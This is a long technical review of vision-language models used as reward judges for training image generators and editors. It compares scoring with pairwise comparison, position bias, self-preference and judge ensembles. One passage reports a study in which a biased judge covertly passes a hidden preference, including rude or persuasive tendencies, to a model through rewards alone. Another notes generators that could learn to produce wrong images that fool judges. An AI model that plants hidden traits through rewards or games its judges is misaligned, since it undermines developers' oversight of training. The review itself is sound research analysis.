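The finished judge, the Thinking Reward Model, gave equal scores to 12.2% of pairs on one image-generation test and 20.7% on another, down from 40.9% and 56.6% for the original Qwen3.5-9B. With half credit for ties, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 68.4% on the first test and from 53.5% to 63.9% on the second. Nearly all of that gain came from the first stage, and training on pairs added only 0.7 and 1.1 points.

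The researchers then used the scores to train three image generators. DPG-Bench and TIIF test how well pictures follow detailed prompts.

| Generator | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.86 → 0.89 | 85.07 → 86.60 | 74.91 → 80.68 | 75.62 → 81.43 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 → 0.73 | 83.84 → 85.28 | 70.84 → 77.60 | 74.82 → 81.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.66 → 0.72 | 84.24 → 86.23 | 72.86 → 78.04 | 72.81 → 76.15 |

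Every result improved, so scores can work well as a reward. FLUX.1-dev gained 7 points on GenEval (on a 100-point scale), close to Pref-GRPO's gain of 7.6. This is only a rough comparison because the two studies used different prompts and settings and report different starting scores.

Bai and colleagues also trained two versions of an image editor, SenseNova-U1.5, one with their own judge and one with EditScore's 72-billion-parameter judge. By step 300, the spread of rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9% with their judge and by 50.5% with EditScore's. They present the wider spread as a more useful training signal, but random error can also widen the spread. The two editors ended up almost equal, at 4.52 and 4.51 on ImgEdit, so the clearer benefit of the new judge is that it is an eighth of the size of EditScore's.

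### How many calls does each format need?

Bai and colleagues' main practical argument concerns the number of calls. Scoring a group of G pictures takes G calls, while comparing every pair in one order takes G(G − 1)/2.

| Pictures per prompt | Scores | Comparisons, one order | Comparisons, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 24 | 24 | 276 | 552 |

Larger groups give the generator more chances to produce a good picture, so the growing amount of computation needed for comparisons is a drawback. Bai and colleagues used groups of 16 or 24 in their training.

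The calls can run in parallel, however, so the delay is smaller than these numbers suggest. Wang and colleagues timed both methods with four prompts per step. For groups of eight, comparisons took 7 seconds per step and scores took 3. For groups of 16, comparisons took 22 seconds and scores took 5, a 4.4-fold difference, although comparisons needed 7.5 times as many calls. These timings cover judging each pair in one order only.

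Comparing only some of the pairs would save calls, but a picture's reward would then depend partly on which pictures it was compared with. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* uses the minimum, two pictures per prompt and one call. The winner gets a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one, with no division by the standard deviation. GRPO would do much the same here, because it turns any two unequal rewards into advantages of 1 and −1, however large the gap between them.

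This design raised FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval and from 83.84 to 85.76 on DPG-Bench. Bai and colleagues report the same starting figures. The result shows that a developer can use comparisons without judging every pair in a large group. It doesn't show that comparisons are better than scores, because the two studies also used different judging criteria and training prompts.

### Learning from pairs, scoring one picture

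Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, combine the two formats. Human preferences usually come as pairs, but a score for each picture is cheaper to use in training. Their method has a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, teach a smaller judge:

1. The teacher sees two pictures and the human preference, and writes reasons for that preference.
2. The teacher reads the reasons again without the preference. If it can't tell from them which picture won, the researchers discard the example. About 72% pass.
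3. The teacher scores each picture separately, with the reasons from the comparison as a hint.
4. An 8B model learns to produce both kinds of judgment without seeing the human preference.

The researchers then used the 8B judge's scores for single pictures to train FLUX.1-dev with DiffusionNFT, a method that also compares rewards within a group. They tested the result on UniGenBench++. The untrained generator's category scores are almost the same as those in *Pref-GRPO*, so the two sets of results should be roughly comparable. The last column averages the ten category scores.

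| Reward used in training | Overall, as reported | Average of the categories |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained FLUX.1-dev) | 60.97 | 60.97 |
| MultiReward (a score without reasons) | 60.12 | 60.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.53 | 64.63 |
| RationalRewards | 70.34 | 67.94 |

The two columns agree for the untrained generator, but for two of the trained ones the reported figure is about two points higher than the average, and the paper doesn't explain why. Pref-GRPO's 69.46 is a plain average, so it is fairer to compare it with RationalRewards' average, which puts Pref-GRPO slightly ahead rather than behind. The hybrid still comes close without comparing any pictures during the generator's training.

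The 8B judge was also a better reward than its own teacher, although the two were almost equally accurate on one test that compared generated images (64.2% and 64.1%). Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a general model's scores vary too much between runs and between similar pictures. This fits the arithmetic above, in which random error makes up a larger share of the advantages when the pictures are similar. Alternatively, the teacher may be worse at scoring single pictures than at comparing two, which the accuracy figures would not show because they cover only comparisons.

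### Adding rewards that use different scales

Many developers reward several qualities at once, and the scale of each reward then matters. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MT-EditFlow*, trained models to make three edits in a row to one image. Qwen3-VL-8B rated how well each edit followed its instruction on a scale from 1 to 5. A separate tool measured how well each edit preserved the rest of the image.

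Suppose four results score 2, 3, 4 and 5 for following instructions and 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for consistency. Adding the raw scores makes consistency almost irrelevant, because the instruction scores are spaced 20 times as far apart. The result with the worst consistency gets the highest total. If GRPO normalizes each set of scores first, both range from −1.34 to 1.34 but in opposite order, so with equal weights they cancel out. The developer can then choose how much consistency matters, for example by giving it a weight of 0.3, which worked best in one of the paper's tests.

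In the experiments, normalizing rewards before adding them gave better results than adding raw rewards, and the gap widened during training. But normalizing first also brings back the problem of close scores. If consistency were 0.950 for three results and 0.951 for the fourth, the fourth would get an advantage of 1.73 for a difference too small to matter. That difference would have had almost no effect if the raw rewards had been added.

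The same study tested an extreme form of coarse scoring, with a reward of 1 when all three edits succeeded and 0 otherwise. If each edit succeeds 30% of the time, all three succeed in only 2.7% of attempts, and about 65% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. Every reward in such a group is zero, so the generator learns nothing from it. Averaging scores on a 1-to-5 scale gave partial credit and produced the strongest and steadiest improvement.

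Huang and colleagues also compared a judge that reasoned before scoring with the same judge answering directly. Reasoning made the scores vary more between runs but brought their average closer to the score each edit deserved. Bad edits, for example, averaged closer to 1. Training worked better when the judge reasoned, which is evidence that reducing bias can help a generator even if random error increases somewhat. The full method raised the overall result of the editor FLUX.1-Kontext-dev after the third edit from 38.71 to 45.56.

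### When position becomes part of the reward

Suppose a judge always picks the first picture shown, and a group contains four equally good pictures. If every pair is shown with the lower-numbered picture first, the win rates for pictures 1 to 4 are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The advantages then run from 1.34 to −1.34 only because of the order.

Position bias doesn't push the generator in any lasting direction as long as the pictures are numbered arbitrarily. Picture 1 is no darker or sharper than picture 4 on average, so the errors cancel over many prompts. Choosing the order at random for each pair helps further, because it spreads around the advantage that picture 1 would otherwise have in all its comparisons.

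A fixed order causes a systematic error when position correlates with some trait of the pictures. For example, a developer might build preference pairs by always showing the new generator's picture first and an older generator's second. A judge that favors the first position would then choose the new generator's pictures too often, and training on those pairs would reinforce whatever distinguishes the new pictures from the old, good or bad.

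The effect is different if GRPO rewards each picture for beating the same reference image. If the new picture is always shown first, a judge that always picks the first picture would pick every new picture over the reference. All the rewards would be equal, so the generator would learn nothing. Ban and colleagues avoid this by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

Neither randomizing the order nor showing both orders helps if some pictures gain more than others from being shown first. The generator would then learn to make more pictures like those.

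*Pref-GRPO* gives a rough idea of how much harm random judge errors do. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random during training, the UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, a loss of about a fifth of the gain over the untrained generator.

When the order is random, a verdict that depends only on position is wrong half the time, so reversing 10% of verdicts is similar to adding position bias that decides 20% of pairs. Reported rates of position bias vary widely around 20%. *AesRM* (2026) found that UniRM, a general reward model that compares videos, changed its preference when the order was swapped in 10.4% of pairs on one test and 29.9% on another. In tests by Bai and colleagues, the rate on image pairs was 25.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 44.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 54.7% for Qwen3.5-9B.

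Random reversals don't exactly match position bias. Position mostly decides close pairs, where a wrong verdict does less harm than a random reversal would. The *Pref-GRPO* judge may also have had some position bias before the researchers added errors, but they don't report how they ordered the pictures.

In text models, a fixed response order can greatly distort a reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order moved one judge's result on an instruction-following test from 75.8 to 29.6. The paper's own method randomizes the order when collecting rewards. These numbers measure the judge's accuracy, not what a model learns from its verdicts.

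Training can also reduce the judge's own bias. The judge in *Writing-Zero* (2025), which compares two pieces of writing, at first tended to prefer the second. During reinforcement learning, its rate of choosing the first moved towards 50%, though a judge with an even split can still give many verdicts that depend on order.

To isolate the effect of presentation order on a generator, a study would need three training runs with the same judge: one that shows it each pair in a fixed order, one in random order and one in both orders. None of these studies reports such a test.

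### When a judge trains its own relatives

Self-preference affects GRPO less than it affects a leaderboard, because all the pictures in a group come from the same generator. If the judge adds two points to every picture from a related generator, rewards of 5, 6, 7 and 6 become 7, 8, 9 and 8. Subtracting the group mean removes the bonus and leaves the advantages unchanged, unless the bonus pushes several pictures to the top of the scale, where they tie.

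A preference for the style of the judge's family would not cancel out within the group, because some pictures will resemble that style more than others, perhaps in their lighting or composition, and will get higher advantages. Over many steps, the generator would move towards the style even if people don't prefer it. This could also happen to an unrelated generator if some of its pictures resemble that style.

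The full bonus matters again when a developer builds preference pairs from several generators. A judge that favors generators related to it would choose their pictures too often, and DPO would train the new generator to produce similar ones.

This risk is probably small for generated images, where OpenAI's and Google's judges showed almost no family preference. It is greater for captions, given the self-scores in Philautia-Eval.

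The closest training experiment uses only text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a hidden preference through its scores alone. Two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. Each model's judge was another copy of that model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal, such as elephants. The reward was how probable each list was under the judge. The model in training never saw the judge's text, and the rules kept the animals' names out of the lists.

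Kim and Choi trained a model for 80 steps of GRPO with groups of eight, then measured which of two animals it favored. They compared it with a copy trained using a judge biased towards the other animal, so that changes common to both runs canceled out. They tested 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed a validity check, and 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's animal, including some in which the lists contained only numbers. The effect disappeared when they removed only the difference between the two judges' rewards.

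The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two names by about 7%. In several of the successful cases, the model's actual choice of animal barely changed. The researchers also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and report that these tendencies can carry over to a model's answers in the same way.

A shared base model mattered for whether the preference transferred. Judges from the other model family also expressed their preference in the scores and changed the model in training, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer. They attribute this to the judges favoring different lists, and say that making those lists more likely did not move the model towards the judge's animal.

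This result is evidence that what a judge passes on through training can depend on whether it is related to the generator. It doesn't test self-preference, because the researchers gave the judges a preference for an animal, not for their own writing. The reward was also a precise probability, which can carry more hidden information than a score from 1 to 10. The result may not apply to image generators, which usually have a different structure from their judges.

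A direct test would be to train copies of one image generator with two equally accurate judges, one from the generator's own family and one from another. People would then compare the pictures without knowing which judge had trained which copy.

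## Does combining several judges make the reward more reliable?

Combining judges makes a reward more reliable only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Averaging four runs of one trained judge raised its measured accuracy by 5 to 7 points with a moderate amount of extra compute. Averaging different models has improved little on the best single judge, because models often make mistakes on the same items.

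### What an average can remove

Suppose k judges score a picture, each with an error of variance v. If any two of these errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is

v × (r + (1 − r) / k).

Here, v is the variance of each judge's error and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Averaging four judges reduces the variance to 0.25v if their errors are independent (r = 0), but only to 0.7v if r = 0.6. At that correlation, adding more judges can't reduce it below 0.6v. In general, averaging k judges reduces the variance as much as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, which is about 1.4 for four judges with r = 0.6.

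Averaging the scores of several judges doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If four judges each score dark pictures half a point too high, their average is also half a point too high. If only one of them has this bias, the average is an eighth of a point too high.

### Running one judge several times

Repeated runs of one judge differ only by chance, so r in the formula is the share of the error variance that comes from mistakes the judge makes every time. Averaging two runs removes half of the random share and averaging four removes three quarters, so the first few runs give most of the benefit.

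*EditScore* tests this on judges of image edits, built from Qwen2.5-VL models of three sizes. In each run, the judge writes its reasons and then gives a score, and the final score is the mean over the runs. The speeds below are for four H100 processors. (The paper contains two sets of accuracies that differ by about a point, and this is the set it reports with speeds.)

| Judge | Accuracy, 1 run | 2 runs | 4 runs | Edits per second, 1 run | 4 runs |
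|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 65.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 37.8 | 16.2 |
| 32B | 68.0% | 71.5% | 73.3% | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 72B | 70.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% | 3.9 | 1.6 |

Four runs of the 7B judge were more accurate than one run of the 72B judge, and about four times as fast. They took only 2.3 times as long as one 7B run because they share the work of processing the images and the instruction.

Some of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, which this benchmark counts as errors. The clearest sign is the result for edits meant to make a portrait more attractive. A single run of the 7B judge was right on 28.4% of these pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have tied often or consistently preferred the wrong edit. Averaging four runs raised the figure to 56.9%. The researchers conclude that the judge has latent knowledge that several runs bring out, but 56.9% is not much better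 than guessing, and averaging can turn ties into guesses without making the judge better at assessing portraits.

Averaging may not fix one of the failures they show. Given the instruction "Make the man handsome", an editor smoothed the man's skin slightly. The judge detected no difference and gave the edit 0 out of 25 for following the instruction. If the judge misses the change on every run, the average is also 0.

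### Repeated runs as a training reward

The same researchers used the 7B judge to train the image editor OmniGen2 with GRPO. The editor learned faster and reached a better final result when the judge ran four times per edit instead of once. Judging took about 18 seconds per training step on eight H100s, around a fifth of the total time, so the extra runs were practical.

The editor's overall score on GEdit-Bench, a test of image editing, rose from 6.28 to 6.68 out of 10 with this reward. It reached 6.73 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 6.42 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model that was not trained as a judge. The comparison with Qwen changes both the judge's training and the use of averaging, so most of the advantage may come from the training. The 7B judge learned from GPT-4.1's scores, and averaging more runs would not remove any consistent preference it picked up from them.

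*EditScore* also argues that a wide spread of rewards matters more than accuracy. A judge trained on GPT-4.1's scores and one trained on GPT-5's were about equally accurate (63.7% and 63.8%), but the first judge's scores had a larger standard deviation (2.87 against 2.53) and led to a slightly better editor. Averaging complicates this argument because it improved training even though it narrows the spread by removing random variation. Spread probably helps when it reflects real differences between edits, and two judges are too few to show more than that.

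### Pomms: a weighted team of caption judges

Different models can have different fixed mistakes, while repeated runs of one model share the same ones. Koyama and colleagues found self-preference in all 12 caption judges they tested in Philautia-Eval, and they combined several of those judges into an ensemble called Pomms. An algorithm adds the judge that helps most, one at a time, and a simple regression model sets the weights. They fitted the weights to 26,382 captions from Nebula, a dataset of human ratings, and used another 3,298 to choose the judges.

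The next table shows how agreement with people changes as the ensemble grows. Agreement is measured as Kendall's tau multiplied by 100, on captions held out from Nebula and on Flickr8k-Expert, an older dataset not used in the fitting.

| Judges | Agreement, Nebula | Agreement, Flickr8k-Expert | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
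| + Eagle2 | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| + LLaVA-OneVision | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |
| + Qwen2.5-VL | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.52 |
| + Phi-3.5-Vision | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.42 |

Koyama and colleagues prefer the five-judge version because its self-preference is closest to zero, and they say that it maintains performance. It scores 56.4 on Nebula, against 56.1 for GPT-4o alone, but on Flickr8k-Expert it scores 59.0, against GPT-4o's 61.5. The three-judge version looks like the better compromise, since its scores agree with human judgments more than GPT-4o's do on both datasets and its self-preference is less than half as large. The larger versions do well only on the dataset that supplied the weights, which suggests that these don't transfer perfectly.

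The drop in self-preference is also weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because the measure compares a judge with the average judge. An ensemble is itself an average, so it will tend to land near the middle even if every judge is wrong in the same direction. The human ratings are the better test, and there the ensemble gained at most 1.2 points over GPT-4o.

Averaging weakened individual judges' preferences for their own captions. InternVL2.5 rated its own captions at 3.03 on this measure, while the five-judge ensemble rated them at 0.34. The figure fell from 2.00 to 0.67 for DeepSeek-VL2 and from 1.83 to −0.90 for LLaVA-OneVision. The negative value means the ensemble rates LLaVA-OneVision's captions lower than the judges do on average.

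Scoring a caption with Pomms requires a call to every member of the ensemble, which is a lot of computation for a reward. Koyama and colleagues plan to train a single small model to imitate the ensemble. They did not use Pomms to train a generator, and its members judged captions rather than generated images.

### VisTW: six judges and one cheap one

A plain average of the judges' scores needs no fitted weights. In *VisTW*, Tam, Pai and colleagues (2025) had six models score four models' answers to questions about photographs from Taiwan of things such as menus and metro maps. The judges scored the answers from 0 to 10 and could consult a reference answer. Three people scored the same answers.

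| Judge | Correlation with people, image shown | Image not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.834 | 0.828 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.824 | 0.819 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.820 | 0.832 |
| GPT-4o | 0.799 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.750 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.735 | 0.736 |
| Average of all six | 0.846 | 0.847 |

The average included two weak judges but still beat the best single judge, by 0.013 with the image and 0.015 without it. It beat a typical judge by about 0.05, which matters to a developer who has no human ratings to identify the best judge.

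These figures also give a rough idea of how similar the judges are. For the average to correlate with people at 0.846 when its members do so at 0.79 on average, the judges must correlate with one another at about 0.85. They agree with each other more than with people. By the same reasoning, adding any number of similar judges would raise the correlation with people only to about 0.86. (This treats rank correlations as ordinary ones and assumes that all six judges' scores are equally spread out.)

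Tam and colleagues decided that the gain was not worth six sets of calls, so they used Gemini 2.0 Flash alone. It was about 36 times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost five cents per model evaluated.

### How independent are different models?

The most direct measurements of shared errors come from judges that read only text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recorded which comparisons each judge got wrong and correlated the errors between judges. Among ten open judges (five models with two prompts each), the average correlation was 0.21. By the formula above, the ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges.

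Stronger models shared more of their errors. On 400 comparisons from RewardBench, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three models come from different companies but are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, so choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee independence.

The errors of strong and weak judges were almost uncorrelated on these comparisons, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five open judges to six proprietary ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%, which shows that weaker judges can outvote better ones even when they add new evidence. On a set of safety comparisons, where the proprietary models had almost no advantage in accuracy,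 the mixed panel did best.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the vote was 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than the best judge.

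More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli estimated how accurate nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would be. Weighting votes by accuracy or modeling each judge's typical errors closed at most 11% of the gap to that estimate, even when the method could use the correct answers.

### Adding a different kind of measure

If models resemble one another too closely, the second opinion can come from something that isn't a language model. Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VLIC*, did this for image compression. Their system stores a photograph as a short code and can reconstruct it in slightly different ways. To learn which reconstructions look best, it trains on preference pairs, which the researchers produce as follows:

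1. Gemini 2.5 Flash sees the original and two reconstructions, A and B, and rates from −5 to 5 which is closer to the original.
2. It rates them again in the opposite order, and the researchers add the two ratings.
3. Three such runs with different random seeds vote on the winner.
4. LPIPS, a small neural network calibrated on human judgments of visual similarity, also picks a winner. If it disagrees with Gemini, the researchers discard the pair.

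Each pair therefore needs six calls to Gemini. On a standard set of human similarity judgments, Gemini's accuracy rose with the number of seeds and then leveled off, as the formula predicts when some errors are the same on every run.

When people compared compressed images, Gemini matched their choices 83.8% of the time and LPIPS matched them 92.3% of the time. If the two judges' errors were independent, keeping only the pairs on which they agree would discard about 21% of these comparisons, and the remaining verdicts would be right 98% of the time. The training pairs are probably harder, because both reconstructions come from the same code and can be nearly identical. Sargent and colleagues show one such pair where Gemini reversed its verdict when the order of the images changed.

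People slightly preferred the system trained on both signals to one trained on LPIPS alone. At the stronger level of compression, the Elo ratings were 858 and 838, which means the system trained on both would win about 53% of direct comparisons. At the weaker level, the ratings were 1112 and 1103, or about 51%. Gemini's contribution may be small partly because the system had used LPIPS in its earlier training.

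For Gemini alone, the comparison relies on automatic measures. FD-DINO and FID compare the overall statistics of reconstructions and originals, and PSNR compares them pixel by pixel.

| Preference pairs from | FD-DINO (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 82.31 | 2.40 | 0.300 | 21.27 |
| Gemini and LPIPS | 67.83 | 2.31 | 0.278 | 21.68 |
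| Gemini alone | 67.68 | 2.10 | 0.280 | 21.29 |
| Gemini and LPIPS, without repeated runs | 68.36 | 2.15 | 0.280 | 21.53 |

For Gemini, this table doesn't support Sargent and colleagues' claim that the combination beats either signal alone. Gemini alone did slightly better on FD-DINO and FID. The combination did better on PSNR and LPIPS, but it was trained to satisfy LPIPS. Repeated runs helped slightly on three of the four measures. Nearly all of the improvement in FD-DINO, the automatic measure the researchers trust most, came from preference training itself, whichever version they used.

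### Wrong pictures that fool several judges

Bhatnagar gives an example of shared errors in judging generated images. In the test described earlier, a VLM picked the best of 16 images for each prompt, and a second VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, approved many of the wrong picks. Both contain a Qwen3 language model, so a quirk of that family could explain the result. Bhatnagar therefore added Idefics3-8B, whose language model is Llama 3.1, and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. People had judged every image in two separate checks.

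| Judge | Wrong picked images passed, check 1 | Wrong images from the trained generator passed, check 1 | Wrong picked, check 2 | Wrong trained, check 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% | 18.8% | 40.9% | 6.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% | 17.7% | 35.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% | 14.6% | 35.7% | 7.9% |

Using a judge from a different family or one four times the size made little difference. All three judges were far more lenient with wrong images that a VLM had picked, which means their errors correlate with the picker's. The percentages don't show how often all three passed the same image, so a vote might catch some of these mistakes. But a judge that passes about a third of the wrong images a VLM picks is a weak check on a VLM, and would be just as weak against a generator that learned to produce such images during training.

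Adding a different kind of judge caught more wrong images. Bhatnagar's second automatic judge uses a detector to find objects, then applies fixed rules to check their number, color and position. When images had to pass both this judge and Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of wrong images that got through fell from 34.7% to 11.0% for picked images and from 18.8% to 7.3% for images from the trained generator.

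Even these two judges did not err independently, because some wrong images are hard to catch by any method. The detector alone passed 13.6% of the wrong picked images. If its errors were independent of the VLM's, both would have passed only 4.7% of them (0.347 × 0.136), less than half the actual figure. For the trained generator's images, the expected figure is 1.8%, a quarter of the actual one.

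Requiring the judges to agree also rejected some correct images, at a rate that depended on where the images came from. Both judges passed 87.4% of the correct images from the trained generator but 77.9% of the correct picked images. Most of this gap came from the detector's color check, which uses the same color classifier as the reward that had trained the generator. Replacing that classifier with one from another source reduced the gap on prompts with colors from 22.8 to 20.6 points in one check and from 23.1 to 12.6 points in the other. Used as a reward, the agreement rule would favor images for being easy for the strictest judge to read as well as for being correct.

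### Average, vote or required agreement?

To compare the rules, suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pairs. In the last column, all three give the same verdict for a shared reason on half of the pairs and judge independently on the rest, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% right | 80% right |
| Majority vote | 90% right | 85% right |
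| Unanimous pairs only | 98% right, 52% of pairs kept | 86% right, 76% of pairs kept |

Correlated judges agree more often than independent ones, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that a panel is good. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. Nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Agreement with a poor judge can even do harm. For example, Seo's 4B judge chose worse pictures on the prompts where a weaker judge agreed with it.

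| Rule | Cost | Data lost | Works against | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of repeated runs | Less than one full call per extra run | None | Random error, ties | Every fixed mistake of the judge |
| Average of different judges | One call per judge | None | Random error, preferences that only one judge has | Shared mistakes |
| Majority vote | One call per judge | None, or only ties | The same, and extreme scores from one judge | Shared mistakes, and it ignores how strong a preference is |
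| Required agreement | One call per judge, plus replacements for discarded pairs | Every disputed pair | Mistakes that only some of the judges make | Shared mistakes, and it adds the blind spots of the strictest judge |

Averaging scores from different judges also requires a common scale. A developer can normalize each judge's scores, as with the combined rewards for image editing, but this risks giving tiny differences too much weight.

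Requiring judges to agree suits DPO better than GRPO. DPO trains on separate pairs, so a developer can drop a disputed pair and generate another. GRPO needs a reward for every picture in a group, so the rule usually becomes a reward of 1 if all judges pass the picture and 0 otherwise. On hard prompts, a strict panel may give every picture in the group a 0.

The best rule for combining judges can also depend on the pattern of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested one filter that gives less credit to agreement among judges with a record of shared mistakes and another that discounts a vulnerable subgroup. Each worked best on the kind of error it was designed for, so they used a small set of examples with trusted labels to choose the rule for each new task. On eight datasets of human-checked factual claims, this procedure chose a plain majority vote every time.
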